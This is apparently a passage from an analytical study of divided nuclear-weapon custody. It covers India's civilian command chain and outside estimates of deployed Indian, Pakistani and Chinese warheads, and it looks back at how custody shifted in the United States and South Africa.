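No serving officer has a seat on the Political Council. Roughly a decade after the 1998 tests, Indian Defence Review published a complaint that India could no longer defend its tradition of leaving the service chiefs out of nuclear decisions, because military operations are the military's responsibility. The government partly addressed this in 2019, when it created the post of Chief of Defence Staff and made its holder the military adviser to the Nuclear Command Authority of India. The adviser has no vote on nuclear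 use, so civilians still make the decision.

In Pakistan, the service chiefs sit with ministers on the body that makes nuclear decisions. India differs in both membership and custody, because civilians make the decision and reportedly also hold the most important weapon parts.

### How an order would travel

The 2003 rules and the reported custody arrangements imply a route from decision to launch. The Political Council authorizes the weapons' use or a higher state of readiness. The national security adviser turns the decision into instructions, which must go to several agencies at once. BARC must release the cores, DRDO must release the assemblies that hold them, and the SFC must bring missiles or aircraft to the meeting point. Scientists complete the warhead, and military crews fit it to its delivery system, then wait for the order to fire.

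Delivery systems also involve a handover. According to The Diplomat's *The Evolution of India's Strategic Forces Command*, the air force was reluctant to give up jets when it had too few, and offered "dual-tasked fighters" instead. The air force controls these aircraft in normal times, and the SFC takes full control for a nuclear mission. The Diplomat describes the SFC and the army as joint custodians of the missiles, which the army's regular missile units operate.

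| Organization | What it reportedly contributes | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| BARC | Fissile core | Department of Atomic Energy, traditionally in the prime minister's personal charge |
| DRDO | Non-nuclear assembly | Defence ministry |
| Army, navy and air force | Missiles, aircraft, submarines and crews | Service chiefs and the defence ministry |
| SFC | Control of nuclear missions | National security adviser, reportedly, for operational orders; otherwise the Chiefs of Staff Committee |

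The last column shows how well the division works as a check. A defence minister has authority over both DRDO and the services and might be able to collect everything except the core. Only the prime minister has authority over all the custodians. In Pakistan, a single four-star officer held the equivalent position. The Indian arrangement should therefore restrain any general, any laboratory director and even a defence minister. It does little to restrain a prime minister, except that the rules give a council the power to authorize use, and a custodian might ask whether the council had met.

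The national security adviser is a possible weak point, because this unelected official passes the council's decision to the people who must act on it. If the custodians accept the adviser's word alone, a dishonest adviser could start the process without the council. A code or a second message directly from the council would prevent that, but India has not disclosed whether it uses either.

The opposite failure, a genuine order that never arrives, seems to have been a serious risk in the 1990s. Power was to pass to the Cabinet Committee on Security if the prime minister could not act, and to state governors and senior state civil servants if an attack destroyed Delhi. Kampani's interviewees said that nobody had briefed any of these people. Even prime ministers received only a short oral briefing, and officials judged at least three of them uninterested and briefed their principal secretaries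 instead. The planners expected any Pakistani attack to be limited and believed India was big enough to survive it.

In 2003 the government approved alternative chains of command for retaliation but did not publish the details. These chains have to reach the scientists as well as the soldiers when custody is divided, because a surviving missile unit with a valid order would have no complete nuclear weapon to fire unless BARC's custodians had also received an order.

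### Civilian control and military readiness

Critics in and around the armed forces say the services could not plan for or rehearse with weapons they never saw. Verghese Koithara, a retired vice admiral, argued in *Managing India's Nuclear Forces* (2012) that India had concentrated on building weapons, neglected the organization needed to operate them, and given the military too small a role.

According to Kampani's interviews, DRDO first tried to fit a bomb to the Jaguar, an Anglo-French aircraft bought from Britain, but the Jaguar sat too low to the ground. It then tried the French Mirage 2000. A senior air force officer recalled that the scientists had developed the bomb without reference to the aircraft, and that it was too long. Its size and weight upset the Mirage's balance, so only a skilled pilot could have taken off with it. Until 1994 DRDO had one modified Mirage and one test pilot,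 with no backup. Another officer said the air force was then considering missions from which the pilot would probably not return.

Before 1999 India's air force did not know who had the codes for arming the nuclear weapons or how a crew would receive them during a mission. It assumed that the pilot would arm the bomb at a set time in flight. The scientists and the air force never practised these procedures together. According to a senior defence official, until the 1999 Kargil conflict the air force did not know what types of nuclear weapon India had, how many there were or what it was supposed to do with them. Only four people at its headquarters knew that the programme existed.

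Improvising would not have been easy. In the early 2000s an air force study found that a single nuclear strike on Pakistan could require as many as sixty aircraft to support the one carrying the bomb. Kampani concludes that India could not deliver a nuclear weapon reliably until 1994–95, and that its leaders did not make the force militarily operational until 1999. *Threats, Institutions, and Nuclear Learning* calls claims that India had an arsenal of disassembled weapons in the 1990s greatly overstated. On that view, India had the parts but no working procedure for assembling them into a weapon and delivering it to a target.

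Defenders of the arrangement reply that India knowingly accepted this drawback to secure civilian control. If the military can't act without the scientists, it can't fully prepare without them either, and a government that will never strike first loses little by being slow. Rao's brief to Kalam fits this reasoning, since it put civilian command and the consent of three agencies alongside speed. The reply is reasonable as far as it concerns delay, because India could accept retaliating a day late.

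The bomb was too long for its aircraft because the air force had been kept ignorant, which divided custody doesn't require. The Russian custodians who keep warheads apart from missile brigades rehearse the handover with dummy munitions. India could have shown the air force the shape of the bomb, trained crews with replicas and practised passing the codes while BARC kept every core locked up. Most of what the critics describe therefore results from secrecy. Divided custody itself creates a narrower problem, which is that more people have to receive and believe an order and more convoys have to arrive.

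A check that nobody has rehearsed is also less likely to stop an unauthorized release. Custodians who have never seen a genuine order will find it harder to recognize a false one, and in a war they may release a core to whoever seems to be in charge.

### Custody moves towards the Strategic Forces Command

Since 2003 the military's share of custody appears to have grown. In August 2025 The Diplomat described the SFC as responsible for handling, securing and storing the weapons as well as launching them. It reported that the command had built its own facilities for warheads and missiles, in addition to those it shares with conventional forces. One is at Morki in Rajasthan, about 300 kilometres from the Pakistani border, and another is near Guwahati in the north-east. The article also expects a storage site near a new submarine base at Rambilli, which has an underground tunnel.

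The evidence for the sites is better than for what they contain. Satellite images can show that a base is in use, but The Diplomat calls Morki only a suspected warhead store and infers its purpose partly from its distance to the border.

Readiness seems to have risen too. Vipin Narang disputes that all Indian weapons remain in pieces, and argues in *Five Myths about India's Nuclear Posture* (2013) that the posture is no longer as minimal as most observers assume. The Diplomat, citing unnamed senior civilian officials and former commanders, makes the more specific claim that India can activate and launch some weapons, especially those meant for Pakistan, within seconds or minutes in a crisis, rather than the hours observers had previously assumed. If so, those weapons can't have their cores in a distant laboratory when a crisis begins. In its 2026 estimate, SIPRI sees sealed missile canisters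 and submarine patrols as possible signs of a shift. In response, CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, disputes that recent changes amount to a new policy.

Clary and Narang argue in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019) that India has been developing the means to destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons before Pakistan can use them. They cite more accurate missiles at higher states of readiness and statements by serving and retired officials that such a strike could be compatible with Indian doctrine. The strike would depend on speed and surprise, and a government could hardly keep either if it first had to collect parts from three custodians. A government that wanted this option would therefore have reason to loosen divided custody.

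Others caution against reading too much into the changes. The Atlantic Council's *Is the Indian Nuclear Tiger Changing Its Stripes?* (2014) summarizes a March 2014 meeting at which Kampani and Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment warned that a military can become better organized without its government changing its stance. *Striking Asymmetries* (Tellis 2022), which draws on conversations with officials in India, Pakistan and China, still calls India's posture "remarkably conservative". Both sides could be right if India keeps a few weapons assembled, or nearly so, and most of the arsenal in parts.

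The scientists may also still have a say even if the military stores more of the weapons. Joint custody, the term in Indian Defence Review, could describe a bunker on an SFC base in which BARC's staff keep the cores behind their own lock. The military could then guard the site, plan around it and train next to it, which would meet much of the critics' complaint. But the scientists' refusal would be a weaker check than it was when the cores were in their own laboratory, because it would depend on a lock and on a few civilians holding out against the soldiers who guard them.

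## Outside estimates of whether warheads are still kept apart

In June 2026 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted some Indian warheads as deployed instead of stored for the first time. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook 2026, put the number at 12, on one submarine. They had not seen the warheads and hedged the estimate heavily. Outsiders estimate where India, Pakistan and China keep their warheads from what they can see, such as bases, launchers and submarines, and from what officials choose to tell them.

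One small team produces most of these estimates. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda lead the Nuclear Information Project at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, which regularly publishes reports on each country's arsenal. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports the Federation's latest figure, about 190 warheads. SIPRI gives the same figure, but the same people produced both, so the match is not independent confirmation.

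### How analysts work from outside

Kristensen and colleagues use government material, press and think-tank reports, and commercial satellite images. They check each item against other sources and talk privately to officials when they can. They have little official material on Pakistan, and they warn that both Indian and Pakistani media embellish. They therefore rely heavily on satellite images, and are less confident in their estimates for Pakistan than in those for most other nuclear states.

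Satellite images clearly show fences, roads, garages and tunnel entrances, but not what is inside a bunker. The analysts have identified a potential warhead store five kilometres from Masroor air base, outside Karachi. The base has three squadrons of Mirages, the aircraft most likely to have a nuclear role. If Pakistan's older F-16s also have such a role, the analysts expect their bombs to be in a weapons complex ten kilometres from the aircraft. The analysts say their greatest difficulty is the lack of reliable data to check the images against, particularly on whether a base has a nuclear mission, a conventional one or both.

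Images can show what has been built at a depot without establishing whether warheads are stored there. By the end of 2025, a depot near Asipovichy in Belarus had a rail transfer site, high-security garages, several layers of fencing, radiation monitors and air defence positions. The president of Belarus had claimed that his country held dozens of Russian nuclear weapons, but Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public visual evidence that the warheads were at the depot.

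Launchers are easier to see than warheads, but a launcher leaving its garrison is weak evidence that it carries a nuclear warhead, because the analysts believe that all of Pakistan's launchers can also carry conventional weapons. Launcher counts are more useful for estimating the total number of warheads. Kristensen and Korda generally assume one warhead per launcher, which gives 162 for Pakistan, and then add 8 for missiles not yet in service. The rule is rough, since they count 24 warheads for Pakistan's 24 Nasr launch vehicles even though each vehicle carries four launch boxes.

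Estimates of plutonium and uranium production set an upper limit on how many warheads a country could have, but they don't show where it keeps them. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Pakistan's stocks could in theory supply between 308 and 569 warheads, but think it has about 170. For India, The Week reports an estimate of about 730 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 170, enough for 140 to 225 warheads at four kilograms each.

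Submarine patrols are also hard to interpret. An analyst may notice that a submarine has left port, but can't tell from that what is inside its missile tubes. Satellite images don't show this either, though they do show that India's two newest ballistic missile submarines are 16 to 18 metres longer than the first two and have eight missile tubes instead of four.

Private remarks by officials may come closer to direct evidence, because a government that spies on another's arsenal may know where the warheads are. Kristensen and Korda cite private conversations with American officials in 2025 for the claim that a Chinese submarine may carry nuclear warheads on patrol. But readers can't find out what such a remark is based on. The officials may also have an interest in how threatening China looks, while some Americans cite Chinese deployments as a reason to expand American ones.

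### What SIPRI counted in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired. They count 4,012 as deployed, nearly all of them American, Russian, French or British.

| | Deployed | Stored | Stockpile | How Kristensen and Korda qualify the deployed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
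| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | "perhaps up to 34", with "considerable uncertainty" |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | "may have started", with "considerable uncertainty" |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | No qualification |
| All nine nuclear states | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | All figures approximate |

Every earlier Yearbook had counted India's whole arsenal as stored, according to *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea*, an India's World explainer on the new estimate. India has been putting missiles in sealed canisters and sending submarines on patrol. Kristensen and Korda think this suggests that India "could be shifting in the direction of mating" some warheads in peacetime. They judge from this possibility that India "may have started" to put a few warheads on one submarine, which patrols only occasionally.

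The figure of 12 seems to be calculated from the capacity of INS Arihant, India's first ballistic missile submarine, which can carry up to 12 short-range K-15 missiles in its four tubes. India has test-launched the K-15 only from that submarine, and the longer-range K-4 probably needs more tests. Arihant would carry 12 warheads only if every tube were full and every missile were nuclear-armed. Because patrols are occasional, the number at sea on an ordinary day could be zero.

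Some of the caution disappeared as the estimate spread. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release for the Yearbook, kept the words "may now occasionally deploy" but did not mention the considerable uncertainty. The Wire, an Indian news site, quoted that phrase and wrote that China and India "have taken to preparedness involving some warheads mounted on missiles". StratNews Global's *India's Deployment Of A Nuclear Deterrent At Sea Catches The World's Attention* mentioned the uncertainty but concluded: "One boat on patrol. Warheads aboard." It also reported that an adviser at Pakistan's SPD had claimed vindication within hours.

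### What "deployed" means

Kristensen and Korda count a warhead as deployed if it is on a missile or "located on bases with operational forces". Stored warheads are in central storage and would need some preparation before deployment, such as installing components or loading them onto launchers.

A deployed warhead can therefore be de-mated. The 4,012 warheads deployed worldwide include about 300 American weapons at bomber bases in the United States, 100 to 120 American bombs at air bases in Europe and about 200 Russian weapons at bomber bases. So roughly 600 of them are at airfields rather than on missiles.

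Pakistan's count of zero deployed warheads depends on the same definition. Kristensen and Korda assign 36 warheads to its Mirage aircraft. If Pakistan moved some of these from the suspected store near Masroor to a bunker inside the base, they would count as deployed, even if nobody had fitted them to an aircraft. The statement that Pakistan stores its warheads separately is also surprisingly firm, given how little evidence the analysts have. It is presumably based on what Pakistani officials have said and the absence of contrary evidence.

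The label also does not show who can refuse to release a weapon. The American bombs in Europe count as deployed, but the US Air Force keeps custody of them, so an allied air force cannot use them without American consent. India's 12 warheads would not be split between custodians in this way, because if they exist they are on missiles in a submarine, and the crew has both the warheads and the missiles.

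### Missiles in sealed canisters

A canister is a climate-controlled tube that protects a missile in storage and serves as its launcher. Crews can move a missile in its canister easily and fire it quickly. Technicians would have to open the sealed tube to add a warhead later, which would undo much of the benefit.

India's World summarizes the case Narang made in 2018. DRDO, which develops India's missiles, had described its Agni-V as launchable from "anywhere at anytime", which implied that the warhead was already inside. DRDO's video of a 2015 test showed the canister's seal intact until launch. Narang concluded that the picture of India's force as de-mated "may no longer be accurate". The Federation of American Scientists (2024) also thought India appeared to be "pre-mating" some of its weapons.

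The video is limited evidence that India stores warheads on its missiles. It shows how the missile can be launched, but a test missile does not carry a live nuclear warhead, and an army unit might keep its canisters without warheads in peacetime and accept the delay of fitting them in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda assign 24 warheads to the Agni-V but count none as deployed. They treat the canisters as a sign that India may be moving toward storing warheads and missiles together.

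If India does seal complete weapons in canisters, the scientists at BARC and DRDO, which reportedly hold the parts of the warhead, lose their power to refuse in a crisis. They would give their consent when technicians closed the canister, perhaps years before there was a launch order to judge. Control would then depend on whoever guards the canisters, presumably the Strategic Forces Command, and on any electronic lock.

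A lock could again make a second organization's consent necessary if that organization held the code. South Asian Voices (2026) suggests that India and China may keep political control in this way. But the people a lock has to stop already have a weapon that is otherwise complete, and they may have time to defeat the lock. A core stored in a distant laboratory is out of their reach for as long as the laboratory keeps it.

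### Submarines on patrol

A submarine cannot easily collect its warheads after a war has started, because it would have to return to a port that the enemy is probably watching. It is useful because it stays hidden while an enemy attacks targets on land. Singh (2026), in *Practice Makes Deterrence*, argues that mating warheads to missiles during a crisis would be difficult and might provoke a strike on the submarines. Even in the best case, a rival would see the mating as escalation. Singh writes that if India refuses to mate the warheads in peacetime, it gives up the real benefit of building three submarines.

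A navy needs at least three ballistic missile submarines to keep one always at sea, because the other two will be in maintenance or in transit (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). India reached that number in April 2026, when it commissioned INS Aridhaman. The new submarine has eight launch tubes, twice as many as either of the first two, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026). But it joined the fleet after SIPRI's January estimate, and the K-4 missile meant for its tubes is still being tested.

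For now, that leaves the K-15, with a range of about 700 kilometres. Singh considers it of limited use against China, and of even less against Pakistan if the submarines patrol the Bay of Bengal, where they will probably operate. Taking live warheads to sea would therefore add little deterrence, which counts against the estimate that India is already arming its patrols, though the navy may still want the practice. In support of the estimate, India's World cites a press report in which a former admiral said that Arihant had nuclear-tipped missiles in its tubes on its first announced deterrence patrol, in 2018. If the admiral was right, SIPRI's estimate came about seven years late, but the admiral is unnamed and the account is second-hand.

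Once an armed submarine sails, BARC, DRDO and the depots ashore can no longer prevent a launch by withholding part of the weapon. The remaining checks are the crew and the leaders who would send the order. The navy could require several officers to act together, or the government could make them wait for a code from shore.

A code brings back the always/never dilemma in a severe form, because war might cut the submarine off from the capital. British submarines reportedly carry letters from the prime minister for that situation. Singh thinks India can do without such letters if it builds several independent communication systems and vets and trains its crews better, because it has plenty of room to hide weapons on land and has promised not to strike first. South Asian Voices argues instead that a submarine needs some advance authority to fire, or at least the physical ability to do so, in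 case an enemy strikes first.

The two proposals differ most if the crew loses contact with Delhi. Under Singh's proposal, the crew would presumably wait, and India would have to retaliate from land. That protects better against a rogue crew, but it relies on the land-based forces, whose possible destruction is the main reason for having the submarines. If the crew can fire without word from Delhi, India can still retaliate after losing its capital, but nobody ashore can stop a crew that misinterprets the loss of contact.

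### Battlefield missiles

Pakistan's Nasr has a range of 70 kilometres, and the government describes it as a "quick response system". Kidwai, the SPD's former head, said Pakistan had expected India to attack with eight or nine brigades within two to four days. The Nasr is meant to deter or stop such an attack. Its launchers have to be close to the fighting, so if the warheads arrive late, Indian troops may already have passed or captured the launchers.

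This argument rests on the weapon's purpose and does not show how Pakistan stores the warheads. Pakistan has not disclosed how long it takes to fit one to a Nasr. A few days may be enough to bring warheads from a nearby depot. Kristensen and colleagues think Pakistan bases its short-range missiles at garrisons along the Indian border, so the trip could be short. The Nasr therefore gives Pakistan more reason to release warheads early in a crisis than to keep them mated in peacetime.

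American intelligence has listed the Nasr as a deployed system since 2013, while Kristensen and Korda count none of its warheads as deployed. Both can be right, because a missile system can be in service with the army while its warheads are in storage.

Once the SPD's guards hand the warheads to a missile unit in the field, they can no longer stop a launch by keeping the depot closed. The SPD may still have an officer with the launch team and codes it can withhold, as Clary and Khan suggested. But South Asian Voices, summarizing work by Arceneaux and Feaver, reports that technical teams at Pakistani nuclear bases can bypass the coded locks in a crisis. If so, the codes may restrain the missile crew but not the technicians, and the SPD would need to be sure of the technicians' loyalty.

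### China's warheads

For decades China kept its warheads, missiles and launchers apart in peacetime and had set procedures for joining them in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda believe that the vast majority of its warheads are still in central and regional storage. Their estimate of up to 34 deployed warheads, compared with 24 a year earlier, is based largely on American claims. The US Department of Defense has indicated that a few mobile missile battalions may receive warheads during peacetime exercises, and that submarines are on patrol almost continuously. China's six submarines carry 72 missiles between them, so one fully armed submarine would account for 12 of the 34 warheads.

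The Department also reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. (SIPRI wrote "hundreds" in its press release.) Kristensen and Korda know of no public evidence that these missiles have nuclear warheads, though they think a few might have them during exercises.

China may also want to keep warheads on some of its missiles so that it can fire back before an attacker's warheads land, which would leave no time to fetch its own from a depot. The Department says China's satellites can detect an incoming long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. If China adopts this plan for its silos, the missiles there will need their warheads attached whenever it expects that it might have to fire.

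The troops who guard the depots would then have no chance to refuse. China may instead require satellites and ground-based radars to confirm an attack independently, as Russia and the United States do. That would guard against a false alarm but would not add a person who can reject an improper order. In November 2025, China reaffirmed its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, and neither the exercises nor the silos show that it has abandoned that policy.

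### The Indian reply

India's defence ministry had not responded to the estimate, according to a BBC Hindi report cited by India's World. Parekh (2026), a research intern at a New Delhi think tank writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Understanding SIPRI's Assessment of India's Nuclear Forces* that a submarine with empty tubes cannot deter anyone, so loaded tubes are a technical requirement of any deterrence patrol. On this view, India has moved from low to medium readiness, but its policy is still not to strike first and to keep most of its warheads un-mated in central storage.

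Parekh makes a reasonable case on policy, since the promise still stands and a few warheads on occasional patrols would not break it. But Parekh concedes the main point about custody by writing that India mates the warheads before a submarine goes on patrol. BARC can then no longer withhold a core from that submarine, whether Delhi regards the patrol as a new policy or a technical necessity.

Parekh also points out that SIPRI relies on open sources, not official declarations. There is a strong case that the inference is too thin, because canisters on land are weak evidence about a submarine, the figure of 12 matches a submarine's capacity, and the missile in question is a poor deterrent. Parekh's own argument doesn't add evidence, because Parekh also infers what the submarine must be carrying from the purpose of the patrol. India could send a submarine to sea for training, or call a voyage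 a deterrence patrol to impress its rivals, without putting live warheads on board.

But the older belief has the same weakness. Kristensen and Korda write that separate storage in India has "long been assumed", and no one can show whether Arihant has ever carried live warheads. India probably keeps most of its land-based warheads apart from their missiles. Whether it arms its submarines is an open question, and it will have stronger reasons to do so once the K-4 is ready.

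### What would settle the question

A record showing that BARC, DRDO or a depot gave complete warheads to a submarine's crew before the submarine sailed would settle the question for that patrol. Matching testimony from named officials on both sides of the handover would be nearly as good. Either would also show who had to consent, which matters more for authorization than the number of warheads.

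Proving that India still keeps its warheads apart from their delivery systems would require inspections. The kind Podvig and Serrat propose for European bases could work at a missile garrison. On a submarine, inspectors would have to check the missile tubes just before it sailed, and a navy that depends on concealment is unlikely to let them.

If satellite images repeatedly showed guarded convoys reaching the submarine base shortly before a patrol and returning to a suspected warhead store after it, the evidence that patrols are armed would be far stronger than it is now. It still would not be proof, because a convoy can carry dummy warheads for practice, as Russian custodians did in Belarus.

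## Opened records: the United States and South Africa

The United States divided custody of its nuclear weapons for more than a decade, and many of the records are now public. The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a top-secret study that officials prepared for their successors. Censors removed many numbers and place names before its release, but specialists still learned from it that they had basic facts wrong. The analyst William Arkin points out in the National Security Archive's *Electronic Briefing Book No. 20* (1999) that every nuclear analyst had believed the first American weapons sent abroad went to Britain, when they went to Morocco.

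South Africa built a handful of weapons, reportedly kept each in two halves, and then dismantled them all. Its records are much less complete.

### Civilians keep the bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of the American stockpile to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency with five commissioners. The AEC developed, made and stored the weapons, and only the president could order it to hand them to the armed forces. Some supporters of civilian control feared that generals would misuse the bomb or pay too little attention to the public.

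A bomb of that period had two main parts, a removable capsule that held the fissile core and what officials called the non-nuclear assembly, into which crews inserted the capsule. At first the AEC kept both parts. In April 1947 its chairman, David Lilienthal, told President Truman that the country had about 13 weapons. None was assembled, and there were no competent teams to assemble them.

Military leaders soon objected to the arrangement. In November 1947 the head of the committee that linked the AEC with the armed forces wrote that the forces could not be ready to use the bombs without "actual custody of the completed weapons". The following year General Kenneth Nichols warned that when "a single function is to be controlled by two masters", failures would come more from confusion about who should do what than from neglect. He also argued that crews could not rely on a weapon they had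 never handled, assembled or repaired.

Lilienthal answered that the services had no experience storing or maintaining the bombs. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for the services. The argument about experience was partly circular, because soldiers could not gain that experience without the bombs. The Indian air force had much the same complaint in the 1990s.

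The dispute reached Truman in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. He had already sent bombers to Europe, but the bombs stayed in the United States. Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked him to transfer the stockpile, and Truman refused. He told the public that custody properly belonged to civil authorities. In his formal reply to Forrestal, he also gave the practical reasons that custody was closely connected to weapons research and that the existing arrangement was efficient. Even this well-documented refusal therefore does not show that his only aim was to check the military.

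By 1950 the AEC could not run its own storage sites without soldiers. At a permanent site called Baker, 11 AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, some 200 of them guards. At least one commissioner thought AEC custody was "an empty concept".

Eleven civilians could not have fought off 200 guards, but an officer who wanted a bomb without an order would have had to deceive or overpower the civilians. The Pentagon later adopted a similar test for American weapons on allied bases, requiring enough control that nobody could obtain a weapon without authorization except by "an act of force". A few custodians can meet that standard, because their presence means that taking a weapon without authorization requires open mutiny rather than a quiet breach of procedure.

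### Korea and the transfer of 1951

After the Korean War began in the summer of 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked to store non-nuclear assemblies in Britain. Truman agreed, and soon approved more for Guam and an aircraft carrier. Transport aircraft were scarce, and storing the assemblies abroad meant that only the capsules would need to be flown over in a crisis. In September a carrier left for the Mediterranean with eleven assemblies on board. The AEC kept the capsules in the United States.

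The captain of that carrier had aircraft, crews and eleven bombs, but the cores were an ocean away. The civilian agency that held the cores could release them only on the president's order.

This complete separation lasted less than a year. In April 1951 Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, found out that the Joint Chiefs had asked Truman for a small number of complete weapons, and called the White House. Truman had already decided to approve the request when he met Dean on the afternoon of 6 April. Truman made the air force chief of staff his personal representative for custody, and the weapons went to Guam in late June. An official summary attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a 1961 White House note, quotes Dean calling the decision the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for part of the war reserve.

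Dean had no power to refuse. The law let the president move the weapons, and Truman had not asked for the AEC's consent. But custody gave Dean a reason to demand a hearing, and he left with the impression that Truman would consult the AEC and the State Department before using the weapons. So the AEC's custody could stop an air force general from acting alone, but it gave the commission only some influence over a president.

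The table, which uses the stockpile figures in the Department of Defense history, shows how custody changed from then on.

| Year | Weapons in the stockpile | Who held the capsules or complete weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 169 | The AEC |
| 1951 | 438 | The AEC, except for a small number on Guam |
| 1953 | 1,161 | The military, for up to one capsule per assembly at some overseas sites and on ships; otherwise the AEC |
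| 1955 | 2,280 | The military, for most weapons at its bases and on ships; the AEC for the most powerful ones and the central reserve |
| 1957 | 5,828 | As in 1955, but with military officers acting as the AEC's custodians at the bases and on ships |
| 1959 | 12,305 | The military, except for a central reserve |

### The argument from delay

The military mainly argued that separation would cause too much delay. In 1952 the president was not persuaded, and told the defense secretary that the weapons he had already approved for overseas should be enough, unless the services had exaggerated how quickly they could fly in the rest. The Joint Chiefs replied that poor communications, transport problems and enemy action would hold up deliveries just after a war broke out, when delay would matter most.

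In 1953 the acting defense secretary argued in the Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons* that the forces needed custody of every completed weapon to be ready. According to the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1953), the acting secretary of state also recommended the transfer. President Eisenhower approved a smaller transfer in June, letting the military have capsules to match the assemblies it was already allowed to keep on ships and at overseas sites where the United States alone could decide.

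The military's requests kept growing, and by October 1954 they would have covered about 45 percent of the stockpile. In August 1955 Eisenhower settled on a compromise. The military would have custody of most weapons at its bases, but the AEC would keep custody of any weapon with a yield above 600 kilotons, even at a military base.

The AEC therefore sent small detachments to the bases to keep the capsules in AEC-controlled compartments. Nobody could put a capsule into one of these weapons unless an AEC custodian approved and was present. The United States came closest in these years to giving an on-site civilian a veto.

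The rules also weakened that power. The custodians had to give up the capsules whenever the president put an emergency transfer plan into effect, and they relied largely on military networks to communicate with their own agency. A custodian who doubted an order might have had to check it over a network run by the military, which was asking for the bomb.

In a practice alert in June 1955, the arrangement caused potentially serious delays in authorizing transfers and notifying the custodians. In April 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson warned that if bombers took off to escape an attack before the president had released the capsules, they would be carrying incomplete weapons and would have to land again before they could strike. Wilson had a strong case, and the problem he described was an example of the always/never dilemma in practice.

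The remedies removed most of the custodians' power. From the spring of 1956, certain senior commanders could declare a defense emergency, which required the AEC's custodians to release all finished weapons even without a specific order from the president. The military could therefore decide on its own to open the civilian stores, although releasing a weapon did not authorize anyone to use it.

Officers then took over the custodians' work, first on ships and aircraft in June 1956, and from February 1957 at every base that held the AEC's high-yield weapons. Wilson had argued that officers would follow the rules as faithfully as civilians. Most of them probably would have, but the armed forces now held both the capsule and the bomber, and no second organization had to consent. According to the summary attached to Belk's memorandum, the AEC stopped making any concerted effort to defend civilian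 control in the spring of 1956.

In February 1959 Eisenhower transferred the remaining high-yield weapons at the bases to the military. The AEC kept the central reserve, which presidential directives soon reduced to less than a tenth of the stockpile. New rules in March 1960 let the Joint Chiefs or higher authority, instead of individual commanders, order the reserve's release. They also required a code word, which the AEC itself sent to its custodians so they could check an order without relying on the military's word. This was a sound safeguard, but by then it covered only a small part of the arsenal.

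### Sealed weapons

By 1959 the military was also receiving "sealed-pit" weapons, whose cores were built in, so civilians could not hold the core while the military held the rest of the weapon. The first ones the Department of Defense history mentions were for air defense and anti-submarine warfare.

Civilians lost custody because the armed forces wanted faster access and two presidents agreed. The AEC had largely given up by 1956, when the high-yield weapons in dispute still had removable capsules. Sealed weapons came too late to cause the loss, but they made it hard to reverse. A later president who wanted to return to the arrangement of 1950 would have had to redesign much of the arsenal or move complete weapons back to civilian depots.

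The military looked for other parts to withhold, especially where allied forces operated American weapons. For slower systems, such as artillery and some ground-launched missiles, an American custodian kept the capsule or, if the weapon was sealed, an arming plug it needed to detonate. The Nike Hercules air defense missile had to stand ready with its warhead attached, so custodians kept the plug and the motor igniters and controlled the firing console. Removing a vital part of the warhead would have delayed a launch too much for the longer-range Thor and Jupiter missiles, so the United States relied on its agreements with the host countries and on an American who controlled the launch.

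In 1960, members of Congress disputed whether the United States still had custody of a nuclear weapon loaded on an allied fighter under American guard. Representative Chet Holifield accepted that a guard beside the aircraft on the ground was almost as good as one outside a storage bunker, but thought the United States lost possession once the aircraft took off. Senator Clinton Anderson thought it had already given up exclusive custody when the weapon was loaded. The Defense Department held that the United States kept both possession and exclusive custody if it controlled the weapon's release.

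Holifield's distinction is the most useful of these for judging how well a check works, because a guard can stop a parked aircraft. Storing a plug separately is a weaker safeguard than storing a core separately, and so is a coded lock, because in both cases the crew already has the rest of the weapon.

### South Africa's vaults

President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, counts five as weapons, because one device was suitable only for an underground demonstration. Kelley was the only member of the international inspection team cleared to examine the designs. He dates most of the usable weapons to 1988 and 1989, so any custody system South Africa had guarded a usable arsenal for only a few years.

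The best-known description of that system comes from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), whose analyst David Albright interviewed people from the programme. Each device's uranium was divided between a front and a back section. Armscor, the state arms company, kept the sections in small vaults inside a larger one at its plant near Pretoria. An Armscor official said that both sections could leave at the same time only after three top ministers and the head of government had each entered part of a code, and that no one knew the whole code.

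The Armscor official did not say which ministers held the codes, and accounts differ on whether the three were ministers or senior officials. Stumpf (1995) does not mention vaults or codes, though Waldo Stumpf headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling. In the South African Defence Force's *Programme for Dismantling of Weapons* (1990), General Geldenhuys clarified the procedures for removing weapons from their vaults, which makes the vaults and a formal release procedure more credible. The evidence for the four-part code is still mainly the word of an unnamed official, whose company had an interest in appearing careful.

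Better evidence may no longer exist. South African History Online reports that the government destroyed an estimated 12,000 programme documents. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) reports that officials destroyed the last of the policy papers on the day of de Klerk's announcement. Kelley adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency lost most of its inspectors' detailed records, and that a clerk destroyed some of them in 2009, a year after they were found.

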